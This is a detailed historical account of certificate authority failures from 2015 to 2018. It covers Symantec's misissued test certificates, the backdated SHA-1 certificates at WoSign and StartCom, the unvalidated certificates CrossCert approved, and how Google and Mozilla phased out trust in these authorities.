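In its report of 2 October, Symantec counted 23 test certificates for domains that belonged to five other organizations. Six were for Google, seven for the browser maker Opera, and ten for three organizations that had not agreed to be named. Symantec said it had done an exhaustive review of over 100,000 test certificates, going back to 1995, to reach this figure.

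Four days later, Google told the other root programs that it had found more. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google had needed only the public logs and "a few minutes of work" to find them. Symantec reopened its investigation on 8 October and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates, for domains belonging to 76 owners.

Symantec also announced a much larger group of test certificates for domains that nobody had registered, such as symantectest01.com. Its first count was 3,073, according to Wilson (2015) in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*, a discussion on Mozilla's security policy list. Symantec reduced the count to 2,548 the next day. Sleevi later gave it as 2,458, probably swapping two digits by mistake.

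These certificates were less dangerous because there was no website to impersonate, although somebody could have registered one of the names later. Until April 2014, the Baseline Requirements allowed authorities to issue ordinary certificates for unregistered names, though the separate rules for extended validation never did. The 2014 change was easy to miss because it only deleted a parenthesis from a definition. Symantec issued the last of these certificates on 6 October 2015, according to the dates it gave Mozilla in 2017. That was four days after it published what it called its final report, and the same day Google circulated its findings.

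Outsiders soon found faults in the new lists too. Rob Stradling of Comodo counted 187 rows, three of them duplicates, in the list that was supposed to contain 164 certificates. Symantec had probably combined the new 164 with the original 23, since the list also included the google.com precertificate from the first batch.

Some of the certificates on the list had not been misissued. Charles Reiss, who had also questioned CNNIC's account, found one of them on a working Australian website. Stradling searched old records from a program that scans websites and found two more that public servers had used in 2011 and 2013. Rick Andrews replied for Symantec that the Australian owner had authorized the certificate and that the other two were properly issued. His replies showed that the list was wrong, and that a month after Google's discovery Symantec still could not reliably separate its test certificates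 from those it had sold to customers.

### Why a review of 100,000 certificates missed what Google found

In its report, Symantec's only explanation for the gap was that its original analysis had left out a set of test certificates. Google asked for a fuller explanation, and Symantec's later statements suggest one.

The first report dealt mainly with the QA tool and the special approval process. In early 2017, Symantec wrote that the incident had "involved more procedures" than a single testing tool. For example, authentication staff had sometimes requested test certificates themselves. A review that started from the known tool and its users could miss certificates issued another way, even if it covered thousands of others.

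Symantec had also failed to update its policy on test certificates after the 2014 rule change, so anyone who checked the certificates for unregistered domains against that policy would have found no problem.

Google could ignore all of this and start from the certificates. Sleevi did not describe the search, but Gervase Markham of Mozilla noted that the Symantec test certificates he had seen carried Symantec's name in the organization field. Searching the logs for certificates that combined this name with someone else's domain would have quickly turned up suspect certificates. One of the entries Stradling looked up was an extended validation certificate for 123Symantec.com that also covered san2.com, a domain Symantec did not own.

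Google could tell from the logs that Symantec's review was incomplete, but not by how much, because the logs held few ordinary certificates at the time. In *Add Symantec Test Certs to OneCRL*, Wilson asked Symantec for the details Mozilla needed to update Firefox's block list. Symantec supplied 51 unexpired test certificates for other owners' domains, none of them with extended validation. Mozilla's engineer Keeler could not find them in any log, and Symantec said it had no plans to add them, so Google could not have found them by searching the logs without Symantec's cooperation.

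Reiss asked whether Symantec's quarterly self-audits had ever picked out any of the test certificates. They very likely should have. A 3% sample of the 2,548 certificates would contain about 76 on average, so even if the sampling rule applied to only half of them, the reviewers would have drawn dozens. Either Symantec left test certificates out of its samples, or the reviewers saw them and found nothing wrong. The second explanation fits well with the outdated policy.

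### Could anyone have used the certificates?

Symantec maintained that the test certificates had never put anyone at risk. It said its tool created a key pair, placed the public key in the certificate request, and destroyed the private key in memory without saving it. If the tool worked as described, nobody could have used the google.com certificate to impersonate Google.

This explanation covers only certificates requested through that tool. Reiss asked whether Symantec made the same claim about the certificates it found later. Markham passed the question on, but Andrews answered only other questions in the discussion.

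Another participant, Kurt Roeckx, asked why Symantec hadn't used a test CA that no browser trusts. Markham supposed that the company wanted realistic tests with the standard root stores. If so, at least some of the tests probably needed a working private key, since a server cannot use a certificate to make a secure connection with a browser without one.

Symantec also claimed that the certificates had never left its test laboratories or the QA machine, but said in the same paragraph that it had sent one to public logs. Markham suggested, charitably, that Symantec meant the private keys had never left. *CA/Symantec Issues*, the record Mozilla compiled in 2017, called the claim hard to reconcile with the logs and added that Symantec's staff would have had access to the private keys. According to a note at the top, Symantec had confirmed that the information on the page was accurate, though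 it isn't clear whether the company meant to concede this point.

There is no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. Symantec's account is quite plausible for the google.com precertificate, which came from the tool and expired after a day. Outsiders could rely only on Symantec's statements about the certificates that were issued in other ways.

They could not see which websites were affected. Wilson asked for the domain names so that Mozilla could decide which certificates were worth blocking. Andrews replied that some owners had explicitly asked for confidentiality, and that only Google and Opera had agreed to disclosure. Mozilla eventually blocked the unexpired certificates by issuer and serial number. Wilson had at first thought Firefox didn't need to block the extended validation certificates, because it would reject a revoked one anyway. Keeler pointed out that if the revocation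 check went unanswered, Firefox would still accept the certificate and only remove its extended validation indicator.

### Three dismissals and a practice dating from 2009

Within days, Symantec dismissed the people it held responsible, three according to Mozilla's record. Markham (2015), *Pre-cert misissuance*, relayed the news by 19 September. In an announcement quoted in iTnews' *Symantec fires staffers after release of bogus Google certs*, Symantec said the dismissed staff had failed to follow policy "despite their best intentions". Symantec also said that it held itself to a "no compromise" standard and that dismissal had been the only possible decision.

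The October report also blamed individuals. In "each isolated case", it said, the root cause was that specific people had violated established policies. This is partly true. The policy on the special approval process did limit it to Symantec's own domains, and somebody requested google.com anyway. Symantec's later report gave three root causes, which Mozilla's record quotes:

1. Symantec went on issuing test certificates for unregistered domains after the 2014 rule change. This accounted for the overwhelming majority.
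2. Some QA staff had access to systems, including old tools, that let them obtain a limited number of test certificates without any review by the authentication team.
3. Authentication staff did not consistently carry out every check when colleagues asked for test certificates, or they requested the certificates themselves.

The first cause was the company's fault, because its written policy was out of date and people who followed it broke the Baseline Requirements. It accounted for about 93% of the total, if the two published lists are roughly right. The second was also mostly the company's fault, because somebody had given the QA staff that access and nobody had withdrawn it. Symantec told Mozilla that the tool dated from 2006. Only the third cause looks like individual misconduct, and even then the word "consistently" suggests a habit that had spread through a team.

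According to Symantec, the first test certificate for a domain registered to someone else dated from 2 January 2009, and the first for an unregistered domain from April 2009. Symantec bought the certificate business from VeriSign in August 2010, so it seems to have inherited the practice and continued it for five years. Mozilla concluded that it "appears to have been common practice". In the discussion of the dismissals, Phillip Hallam-Baker thought that controls which had worked well for 20 years had eroded.

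Symantec's staff issued roughly 185 test certificates for other people's registered domains over more than six years, or about one every two weeks. An ordinary authority should not issue any, and no manager or reviewer had stopped the practice. The number is still small compared with the 100,000 test certificates Symantec said it had reviewed, which suggests that most of the staff knew to use the company's own domains.

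Three people could hardly have been responsible for all of this. Symantec dismissed them before it had finished its first review, when it believed that only a small number of certificates were involved. The dismissals may have made other employees more careful, but they may also have discouraged anyone who had done the same thing from coming forward, when Symantec needed to know about every case. Reiss worried that the company would settle on an explanation such as "employees failed to follow written procedures". He thought browser makers would learn nothing from that about how to prevent the next case, and he wanted Mozilla to ask about training, monitoring and tool design.

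### What the auditors found

KPMG audited Symantec for the year from December 2014 through November 2015. Besides the test certificates, the audit reports listed employees with unauthorized access to certificate issuance, a failure to review application and system logs, and a failure to renew background checks on trusted staff. The dates that Symantec gave Mozilla in 2017 suggest that these problems don't explain the whole affair.

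| Failure | Began | Discovered | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to issuance | Not stated; the tool dated from 2006 | September 2015 | October 2015 for the tool, June 2016 for the rest |
| No review of system logs | September 2015 | January 2016 | January 2016 |
| Background checks not renewed after five years | October 2015 | February 2016 | June 2016 |

If these dates are right, the log reviews lapsed in the month when Google found the precertificate, and the background checks lapsed afterwards. Neither could have caused six years of misissuance. Presumably staff had been reviewing the logs before September 2015 without noticing the test certificates, or without seeing anything wrong with them, which is more worrying than a lapse of four months. The background checks had even less to do with it, because nobody suggested that the employees were criminals or had lied about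 their past. (The checks may have expired together because October 2015 came about five years after the takeover from VeriSign.)

The unauthorized access mattered because it let QA staff obtain certificates without review. Symantec repaired the tool within about a month, then spent until June 2016 reviewing its other systems and correcting cases where people had more access than their jobs required. The length of that review suggests the tool was not the only problem.

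The audits did little to uncover the test certificates. KPMG reported them only after Google had made them public, more than six years after the practice began. An auditor who sampled a test certificate would have found an internal request with an internal approval.

Several of the same findings appeared in the audit for the first half of 2016. Symantec had split that year's audit in two, and Mozilla suspected it did this to avoid a critical report covering the full year. Mozilla had not objected to the 2015 findings when it received them, and thought it unreasonable to punish Symantec for them later. *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (Markham, 2017) rated the test certificates a "major" issue but the 2015 audit findings only "informational".

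### Google's demands

Sleevi was more troubled by the failed investigation than by the google.com certificate. Symantec had misissued certificates for years and could not determine the extent of the problem, even after an alert from Google and an audit of its own. Google therefore wanted a way to monitor Symantec that did not depend on Symantec's investigations.

From 1 June 2016, Google required every new certificate issued by Symantec itself to comply with Chrome's Certificate Transparency policy, or Chrome might show users a warning. Symantec had already offered to extend logging to its other products. Sleevi argued that logging ordinary certificates would have revealed much more of the problem and might have exposed it sooner. The 51 unexpired certificates that Keeler could not find in any log support this argument.

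Google also asked Symantec to publish a post-mortem explaining why it had missed the certificates Google found, with each breach of the rules and its cause. Symantec had to provide a schedule of corrections, which could remain confidential, and then undergo an assessment against three WebTrust standards. Finally, an outside security auditor was to test three claims:

- that the tool had never exposed private keys to employees
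- that employees could not have used it to get a certificate whose private key they controlled
- that nobody could easily alter or delete Symantec's audit logs

The last claim supported the other two, because an auditor reviewing several years of activity would depend on those logs. The second claim mattered most for insider misuse. Even if the tool normally destroyed the keys it made, an employee might have been able to give it a public key from a pair made elsewhere, and so obtain a working certificate for google.com.

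Mozilla adopted most of these demands. Wilson left out the separate WebTrust assessment because Symantec's annual audit was due anyway. She also rejected a proposal that Symantec notify all its customers, because customers could do nothing useful with the information and another authority might be no safer. A participant asked whether Firefox would enforce the logging rule itself but got no answer in the discussion, and for years, of the two browsers, only Chrome enforced it.

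One participant, Peter Kurrasch, objected that anyone could use the logs to compile a list of Symantec's customers and send them convincing fake warnings about the incident. This is a drawback, but a small one for public websites, because every site shows its certificate to anyone who connects.

### The remedies, and a check in the wrong place

Symantec engaged Deloitte to look for other misissued certificates. According to Symantec's description, which Wilson quoted in *Symantec Action Items regarding misissued test certs*, Deloitte started from the about 2.18 million Symantec certificates active on 3 November 2015. It scored them for risk, examined the documents for the high-risk ones by hand, and checked a statistical sample of the rest.

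This was a much better design than Symantec's first review because it began with every active certificate, whether or not anyone had labeled it a test. But it left out expired certificates, which must have included many issued since 2009. Symantec also approved the scoring method and supplied the documents, so a false but complete file could have passed. When Symantec published updated lists in April 2016, it marked more misissued test certificates that it had identified since October.

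Deloitte's work, as Symantec described it, also did not address whether employees could have kept private keys. Wilson's progress report on this question mentioned Deloitte's search, KPMG's annual audit and a further KPMG assessment still to come, but gave no finding about the keys. She later closed the matter as complete. Symantec said KPMG's further assessment raised no objections, but it may not have tested this point. In its 2017 record, Mozilla still assumed that staff had had access to the keys.

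Symantec tightened its internal rules for tests. According to questions and answers that Symantec published in January 2017, senior leaders in both QA and production operations now had to justify any use of a privileged test tool, and the heads of engineering and policy compliance had to approve it. Symantec promised quarterly reviews of who could issue certificates and retrained its QA and authentication staff. It did not retrain the outside partners that approved certificates on its behalf, because they had no access to the test tools.

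Symantec's most useful remedy was to add code that checked that the domains in a test certificate were its own, so that the rule no longer depended on people remembering it. But in early 2016 the test systems again signed certificates that they should have blocked. Wilson relayed Symantec's explanation that the check ran only after the signing step. These were probably the six additional test certificates that Symantec reported to Mozilla, the last of which it issued on 7 March. Symantec then moved the check so that it ran before the systems signed either the precertificate or the certificate.

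The order matters because nobody can undo a signature. A check that runs before signing prevents a bad certificate, while one that runs afterwards can only report it, and the authority then has to revoke the certificate and hope that nobody has both a copy and the key. The mistake did little harm here, but it shows that even a company under close scrutiny, with a specific promise to keep, could install a safeguard that did not prevent what it was supposed to.

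### Was CNNIC treated more severely?

Google had removed CNNIC's roots less than six months before it found the precertificate, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Sacks Staff After Issuing Unauthorized Google Certs* mentioned that decision. On Mozilla's bug tracker, a commenter asked Wilson how Symantec's case differed from CNNIC's and why the penalties were different. The commenter also asked how many times an authority could fail, and argued that unequal penalties exposed Mozilla to legal risk. Wilson referred the commenter to Mozilla's policies and earlier discussions.

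The objection is strong, because CNNIC had signed one bad subordinate certificate and then cooperated, while Symantec had misissued test certificates for more than six years and published a wrong total and a misleading account of how they were discovered. Mozilla's policy made "ongoing" practices grounds for removal, and Symantec's qualified. Yet Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC, while Symantec only had to publish the ones it issued.

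But CNNIC had given MCS the power to sign certificates for any website, whereas each of Symantec's test certificates covered only the names written in it. As far as anyone knows, no outside company received any of Symantec's misissued certificates, and their private keys may not have survived. CNNIC had also acted deliberately, while the evidence suggests that Symantec was careless and had an outdated policy.

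These differences justify a lighter penalty for Symantec, though perhaps not one so much lighter than CNNIC's. Symantec's size probably explains some of the gap. It had thousands of times as many certificates in use as CNNIC, so removing its roots at short notice would have broken far more websites. Google and Apple also each ran a subordinate CA under one of Symantec's roots, so a sudden removal could have affected their own services. Neither Google nor Mozilla gave size as a reason in 2015, but a browser maker would find it hard to ignore, and a large authority could reasonably expect more patience than a small one.

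When Mozilla reviewed Symantec's record in 2017, Markham listed the test certificates among the major issues, alongside failures by Symantec's partners and customers. Browsers removed the company's root certificates in 2018.

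## Symantec, 2016 to 2018: partner misissuance and removal from browsers

While Symantec was still carrying out the remedies Google had demanded over its 2015 test certificates, browser makers caught two smaller authorities putting false dates on certificates to get around a ban. They were WoSign, the Chinese company whose chief executive, Richard Wang, had questioned CNNIC's punishment, and StartCom, which WoSign secretly owned. Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from both about two months after the first public report. Symantec's next scandal broke in January 2017, and Chrome did not finish removing its certificates until late 2018.

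### False dates at WoSign and StartCom

An authority signs a short hash of a certificate rather than the whole file. For years the usual hash function was SHA-1, but it had become weak enough that an attacker might build two certificates with the same hash, get the harmless one signed, and copy its signature to the other. The Baseline Requirements therefore banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browser makers meant to enforce the ban by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate with a later notBefore date, but the authority writes that date itself and could backdate it.

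Some payment companies still needed SHA-1 because their older equipment could not handle its replacement, SHA-256, and they could ask for an exception. After a public discussion in February 2016, the browser makers reluctantly let Symantec issue a few SHA-1 certificates for the payment processor Worldpay.

The inquiry into WoSign began on 17 August 2016, when GitHub's security team told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. *Incidents involving the CA WoSign* (Markham, 2016) explained a week later that an applicant who controlled only a personal page under github.io had obtained a certificate for github.com through a flaw in WoSign's free service. The applicant had reported the flaw in 2015, and WoSign revoked the GitHub certificate. But it missed another certificate that the applicant had obtained the same way for a university, so it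 had probably never searched its records for further cases.

Markham's list also included an incident from July 2016, in which changing one parameter in a request to StartCom's automatic service produced a WoSign certificate signed with SHA-1 and dated 20 December 2015. WoSign denied backdating the certificate and said it had stopped using the code on that date. Markham wondered how StartCom had come to run code that WoSign had abandoned.

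Investigators then looked for other certificates with that date, which was a Sunday. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* counts 62 from WoSign, including two that the researcher had obtained by changing the parameter. Almost all of WoSign's other certificates of this type were issued during Chinese office hours, with a visible dip at lunchtime, which suggests that staff issued them by hand. The 62 were spread across all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it more likely that the dates were false than that staff had worked around the clock on a Sunday.

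It had proof for six of the 62. These were extended validation certificates, so they carried timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs, which WoSign could not alter. The timestamps were 10 to 28 days later than the dates written in the certificates. WoSign had issued 898 certificates with such timestamps, and the two dates differed by more than 51 hours only in these six. WoSign admitted that the six and the researcher's two were misissued, blamed delays and a software bug for the six, and insisted that the other 54 were genuine.

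A certificate for Tyro, an Australian payment processor, tied StartCom to the same practice. Tyro's SHA-1 certificate from GeoTrust, a Symantec brand, expired on 7 June 2016. The next day a SHA-1 replacement from StartCom appeared in the logs, dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. Mozilla found it much more plausible that StartCom had backdated the certificate to avoid the public exception process than that Tyro had bought it six months early from a supplier it had never used.

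WoSign had bought all of StartCom on 1 November 2015, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. Mozilla's rules required WoSign to disclose the purchase, but it denied it. Two changes in StartCom's certificates suggested that the denial was false. In December 2015, their serial numbers took on an odd pattern already present in WoSign's, in which the first hexadecimal digit was always between 1 and 6. The days when StartCom issued few certificates also moved from Friday and Saturday, the weekend in Israel, to Saturday and Sunday.

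This was misuse by management. Mozilla concluded that managers had directed StartCom to misissue certificates "WoSign-style". Customers such as Tyro presumably wanted the backdated certificates, so these were not unauthorized in the usual sense. But the managers deceived the browser makers and exposed users to a signature method that the industry had abandoned as unsafe.

### A date cutoff for people who falsify dates

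Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (24 October 2016) announced that Firefox would reject any certificate from WoSign or StartCom that was dated after 21 October. Mozilla also blocked the backdated certificates it had identified and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's problems.

Mozilla's use of a cutoff by issue date was odd, because WoSign and StartCom had just falsified issue dates. Wilson (2016), in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom*, wanted to respond much as Mozilla had to CNNIC, but there were too many certificates to list. Mozilla instead threatened to remove all the companies' roots immediately and permanently if anyone found further backdating.

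Google relied less on the companies' honesty. Whalley's *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced on 31 October that Chrome would use the same 21 October cutoff. From Chrome 56, at the end of January 2017, Chrome would trust an older certificate only if it satisfied Chrome's logging policy or belonged to a domain on a list of known customers. Google based the list on a ranking of the million most popular websites and shortened it over several releases. O'Brien's *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017) said that Chrome 61 would drop the list around mid-September. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) scheduled the removal of the roots for that release in January 2018.

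WoSign had offered to issue certificates only for the Chinese market. Mozilla refused because it thought its users in China needed trustworthy authorities as much as users elsewhere did.

Ristic (2017) wrote that many websites ran into trouble even though browser makers had generally tried to keep existing certificates working. One StartCom customer replied to O'Brien that the customer's certificate dated from 2015, well before the "shenanigans", and that an extended validation replacement would take about four weeks.

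### CrossCert and the word "test"

By 2017, Symantec had four outside partners that acted as registration authorities for website certificates: CrossCert in South Korea, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur. A partner could carry out every step of issuing a certificate, using Symantec's signing systems, and the certificate did not show which partner had handled the request.

On 19 January 2017, independent researcher Andrew Ayer reported that he had searched the public logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates containing the word "test" or "example", issued by several authorities. Symantec traced 127 to its own systems, and CrossCert had handled every one. Symantec disabled CrossCert's access that evening and the next morning revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid.

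Symantec's software had flagged most of the misissued certificates at the time. It held any request that contained a risky word, such as "test", a famous brand or a string common in scam domains, until a trained employee cleared the flag. In *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), the company said that CrossCert's staff had overridden the flags with their managers' authorization and without consulting Symantec. It said these employees had completed its annual training and passed its exams, so they had been taught to issue only fully validated certificates.

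The managers had a commercial reason. CrossCert had begun to offer customers a trial certificate to let them check whether their users' devices accepted Symantec's root before they bought more. It wrote "test" in the organization name field to make these certificates easy to find when the customer was ready to have them revoked. Symantec (2017) dated 106 of the 127 certificates to between July 2016 and January 2017, and CrossCert had issued 12 of those for its own tests. The other 21 dated from 2010 through 2012.

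Some of the certificates contained domains that neither company owned and nobody had validated. One was for dev119money.com, an unregistered domain that somebody had entered by leaving out the dot after "dev". A genuine domain check would have caught the mistake. Three others contained "example" but not "test", so the filter did not flag them.

Mozilla asked whether anyone at Symantec ever reviewed the logs of overridden flags. Symantec answered "No" and promised to start. Medin explained that the filter was deliberately cautious, so most flags were false alarms that staff rightly cleared. It is understandable, then, that nobody investigated each override, but a monthly count of overrides by partner and flagged word might well have shown that CrossCert kept clearing the same word. Symantec also rescanned each day's certificates the following day, but only for technical properties such as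 key length and expiry, so the second scan would also pass a certificate for an unvalidated domain.

The flag was a reasonable safeguard against a careless employee at CrossCert, but not against CrossCert's managers, because Symantec had let them clear it. CrossCert's staff had also missed the retraining that followed the 2015 test certificates.

There is no evidence that anyone used the 127 certificates to impersonate a website, and CrossCert or Symantec revoked nearly all of them within weeks. Browser makers were more concerned about the thousands of other certificates that CrossCert and the other partners had approved without anyone at Symantec checking them.

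### Audits that nobody read closely

When Markham asked how Symantec ensured that its partners followed the rules, Symantec pointed to training, the automatic checks and, above all, the partners' WebTrust audits. It had a clean report on CrossCert from Ernst & Young's Korean office for July 2015 to June 2016. All 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, so Symantec argued that the audit could not have found them. That is correct, but it is also a good reason not to rely on a yearly audit.

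The audit was also narrower than Symantec had realized. According to the auditor, CrossCert supplied a full list of the CAs it could issue from, then reduced the number to be sampled in order to save money. The auditor's report did not mention the reduction. Symantec noticed only in early 2017, although it could have seen the gap earlier by comparing the report with its own list of CrossCert's privileges.

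Mozilla found problems at other partners too:

- Certisur had only the general WebTrust audit. It had never had one against the Baseline Requirements, which contain the rules for validating domains.
- Certsuperior used an unlicensed auditor until 2016. An audit then found that poorly trained people were issuing certificates, that staff without a trusted role could also do so, and that the network was insecure. Symantec had the company fix this over 90 days but did not check the certificates it had issued in the meantime until it closed the whole partner program.
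- Three of the four partners had issued extended validation certificates in 2014 and 2015 without the audit required for them. Symantec rechecked those certificates, but it did not block the partners from issuing more or report the matter to Mozilla as misissuance.

Certisign's audits seemed to be in order, though its latest was late.

Mozilla concluded that Symantec's claim of oversight "rings fairly hollow", and that only luck had kept CrossCert's problems from occurring at the other partners, though it praised Symantec for closing the program quickly. Mozilla also noticed that a partner's bad audit did not show up in Symantec's own audit, so a browser maker that read only the main report would have seen nothing wrong.

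Symantec had also been lax with its subordinate CAs. The bank UniCredit held an unconstrained subordinate CA certificate, which required a proper audit under Mozilla's 2013 rule. UniCredit had no such audit and kept issuing certificates that broke the technical rules. When Mozilla surveyed authorities in March 2016, Symantec said it had disclosed all its subordinates and their audits, but it had left out UniCredit, which it called an oversight. Symantec eventually told the bank to stop issuing, but revoked the bank's CA certificate only after UniCredit issued another certificate in October 2016. For years Symantec had also cross-signed the US government's certificate system, which had several unaudited CAs. The cross-signing made browsers accept the government's certificates, though Mozilla had never admitted the system to its root store.

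### Should Symantec have revoked everything?

At the time, the Baseline Requirements required an authority to revoke any certificate within 24 hours of learning that it had been issued against the rules. Symantec's partners had approved more than 30,000 certificates that were still in use, including over 10,000 approved through CrossCert. CrossCert's records of its validation phone calls were incomplete, so for some of its certificates nobody could confirm that the checks had taken place.

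Symantec decided to revalidate CrossCert's certificates as if they were new requests and to review the other partners' files. Medin wrote that revocation can seriously disrupt customers, so authorities should reserve it for "clear security risks". Sleevi replied with several pages of questions, including whether Symantec believed it could ignore requirements it disagreed with.

Symantec's concern for its customers was reasonable, and browser makers soon had to make similar allowances. But an authority benefits from granting itself an exception, because it loses money and goodwill with each certificate it revokes. Reviewing the other partners' files was also a weaker check than it sounded because, as Mozilla pointed out, the audits gave reason to doubt those files.

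### Google's proposal and Symantec's objection

On 23 March 2017, Sleevi proposed a penalty on behalf of the Chrome team, which had lost confidence in Symantec. Chrome would reduce the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec's certificates from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64. Newly issued certificates could last no more than nine months. Chrome would also immediately stop showing the extended validation indicator for Symantec's customers, for at least a year. Site owners could stay with Symantec, but they would have to replace their certificates, with fresh checks, far more often than a competitor's customers.

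Sleevi wrote that the number of misissued certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec publicly objected the next day, calling Google's post "irresponsible" and its claims "exaggerated and misleading" (CircleID, 2017). Its main complaint was that the true figure was 127, according to a copy of the statement on the blog of the commentator Bernoff.

The two companies' figures differed because Google's almost certainly covered every certificate the four partners had approved, while Symantec's covered only those with a proven fault. Symantec was right that nobody had shown 30,000 certificates to be wrong. But a certificate is supposed to be evidence that somebody checked, and for most of the 30,000, Symantec had only its partners' word that anyone had.

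Site owners also objected. One, who had already lost a StartCom certificate, accused Google of hurting tens of thousands of innocent customers to punish Symantec, and said Google should make Symantec redo the checks instead. Another participant answered that if an authority proves untrustworthy, browsers can't safely trust anything it has signed. A developer who did not object to the penalty found the schedule confusing and struggled to work out when a given certificate would fail.

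Mozilla was conducting its own investigation, and in April Markham gave Symantec time to propose a remedy, as Mozilla had done for WoSign.

### Handing issuance to another company

The Chrome team met Symantec on 12 May. A week later, Markham (2017), in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*, relayed a very different plan. Symantec would rebuild its systems from scratch, and independent authorities would validate and issue all its certificates until browsers accepted the new systems. Symantec could still sell certificates under its own name and collect customers' documents, but it could not do any of the validation.

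In return, Google dropped its plans to impose the nine-month limit and remove extended validation. A new certificate could have the normal maximum lifetime if the outside authority had redone all the checks, or about 13 months if it reused Symantec's earlier ones. Symantec welcomed the proposal as less disruptive.

Kathleen Wilson's most serious concern about Symantec was its use of outside companies. She was not particularly worried about checks done by its own staff, so she thought it safer for Symantec to hire more people and undergo more audits.

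Her objection is reasonable, since Google was responding to a failure of delegation with more delegation. But the new delegate would have much more to lose than CrossCert, which had no roots of its own at risk. The delegate had to be an established authority whose own roots Android and Chrome OS had trusted for at least two years, and Google would treat any misissuance under Symantec's name as if it had occurred at the delegate's own CAs. Symantec would remain responsible too. Symantec had barely read CrossCert's audits, but under Google's plan no audit in the first year could cover more than 90 days.

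Symantec chose DigiCert for the role, according to Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017). Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert that autumn, so the temporary arrangement became permanent and the company stopped being a certificate authority.

### The removal, in stages

Darin Fisher of Google announced the final dates on 27 July, and Markham (2017) relayed them in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. Google repeated them for a wider audience in September, in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

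1. By 1 December 2017, the outside authority would be ready to issue. Anything that Symantec's old systems signed after that day would stop working in a later version of Chrome.
2. Chrome 66, due on 17 April 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016.
3. Chrome 70, due on 23 October 2018, would reject everything from the old systems, whatever its date.

Mozilla planned the same two removals for Firefox 60 in May 2018 and Firefox 63 in October, though the second seems to have been delayed to a later release. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Google phased in its final step, turning on the block for a growing share of Chrome 70 users until it reached all of them, and then making it the default in Chrome 71.

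Google chose 1 June 2016 as the dividing line because Chrome had required Symantec to log its certificates from that day. Older certificates might not be in any public log, so Google removed trust in them first.

The main reason for the long schedule was Symantec's size. According to Sleevi's proposal, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates as of January 2015. That share had since fallen, but Symantec certificates still made up 42% of Firefox's certificate checks. Sleevi warned that the 42% figure overstated the problem because it gave extra weight to busy websites, many of which renewed their certificates automatically. Still, an overnight removal would have put warnings on a large part of the web. Some sites also could not easily switch, because Symantec had bought several of the oldest authorities and some old devices recognized few others.

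Fisher also explained why the first removal could not come sooner. Chrome 62, in October 2017, would leave site owners too little time. Chrome 63 would arrive in December, when many companies forbid changes to their systems, and preparations for Chrome 64 and 65 would fall around the year-end holidays.

Several people on Mozilla's list found this unconvincing. Mozilla had proposed 1 December 2017 for the first removal. Alex Gaynor argued that four months was enough time for anyone to replace a certificate, and that a company facing a holiday freeze could do it earlier. He also thought authorities should not profit from drawing out the process. Jonathan Rudenberg pointed out that Symantec had known since March that its customers might need replacements and had apparently done nothing to prepare them. This suggested that Symantec did not expect much difficulty.

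J.C. Jones of Mozilla also wanted to move faster but saw little benefit in Firefox going first, because Chrome's much larger group of users would remain exposed until April whatever Mozilla did. Firefox's users, meanwhile, would wonder for months why some sites worked only in Chrome. Mozilla settled on roughly Google's timetable, so in practice Google, whose browser had the most users, decided how long Symantec's old certificates would last.

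### Was Symantec too big to punish?

One participant in the July debate complained that Symantec was still playing "to big to fail". The dates give some support to this view.

| Authority | Problem became public | Cutoff for new certificates | When Chrome dropped existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNIC | 23 March 2015 | 1 April 2015 (in Firefox) | After a limited time on an allowlist |
| WoSign and StartCom | 24 August 2016 | 21 October 2016 | January to September 2017 |
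| Symantec | 19 January 2017 | 1 December 2017 | April to October 2018 |

CNNIC was cut off nine days after exposure, WoSign after 58 days and Symantec after 316. Site owners with old Symantec certificates had almost nine months' notice of the first removal in Chrome, while some of WoSign's customers had three months. The cutoff also affected Symantec less, because customers could keep buying its certificates from the outside authority without a break. The misissuance exposed in January 2017 was not Symantec's first offense. It stayed in Chrome for three years after the google.com precertificate of September 2015.

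Size explains only part of the difference. WoSign's managers had deceived Mozilla about the dates and the purchase of StartCom, and kept denying both until the evidence was overwhelming. A browser maker can't safely give a long transition to people who are likely to abuse it. Symantec was slow, defensive and often wrong about its own systems, but neither Google nor Mozilla showed that it had tried to deceive them. A small authority with Symantec's record might have got more time than WoSign, though probably not 316 days.

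By the time browsers removed Symantec, it was easier to replace because site owners had plenty of other authorities to choose from. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* (2018) examined about 31 million valid certificates from one of Google's logs in June 2017. Let's Encrypt, which had not existed in 2013, had issued more than half of them, and Comodo and GoDaddy had both overtaken Symantec, the former market leader. If one authority had still dominated the market, Google and Mozilla could have set the same deadlines, but they would have found it much harder to keep to them.

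Symantec's size delayed its punishment but did not prevent it. Much of the extra time was for its customers, who had done nothing wrong, but the company benefited too, because a business with many months of guaranteed operation is easier to sell than one that browsers have just cut off. The delay put users at risk, because certificates issued before June 2016, many of them in no public log, kept working in Chrome for 15 months after Ayer's post.

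## 2019 to 2026: what still slips through when certificates must be logged

By the end of 2018, Chrome and Apple's software rejected new certificates that were missing from the public logs, so an insider who wanted to fool their users had to leave public evidence. Since then, probably the best-documented case of an authority's staff issuing unauthorized certificates has been at Fina, a Croatian state financial agency that also runs a small certificate authority. Its unauthorized certificates were in the logs for up to a year and a half before anyone complained.

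### Twelve test certificates for 1.1.1.1

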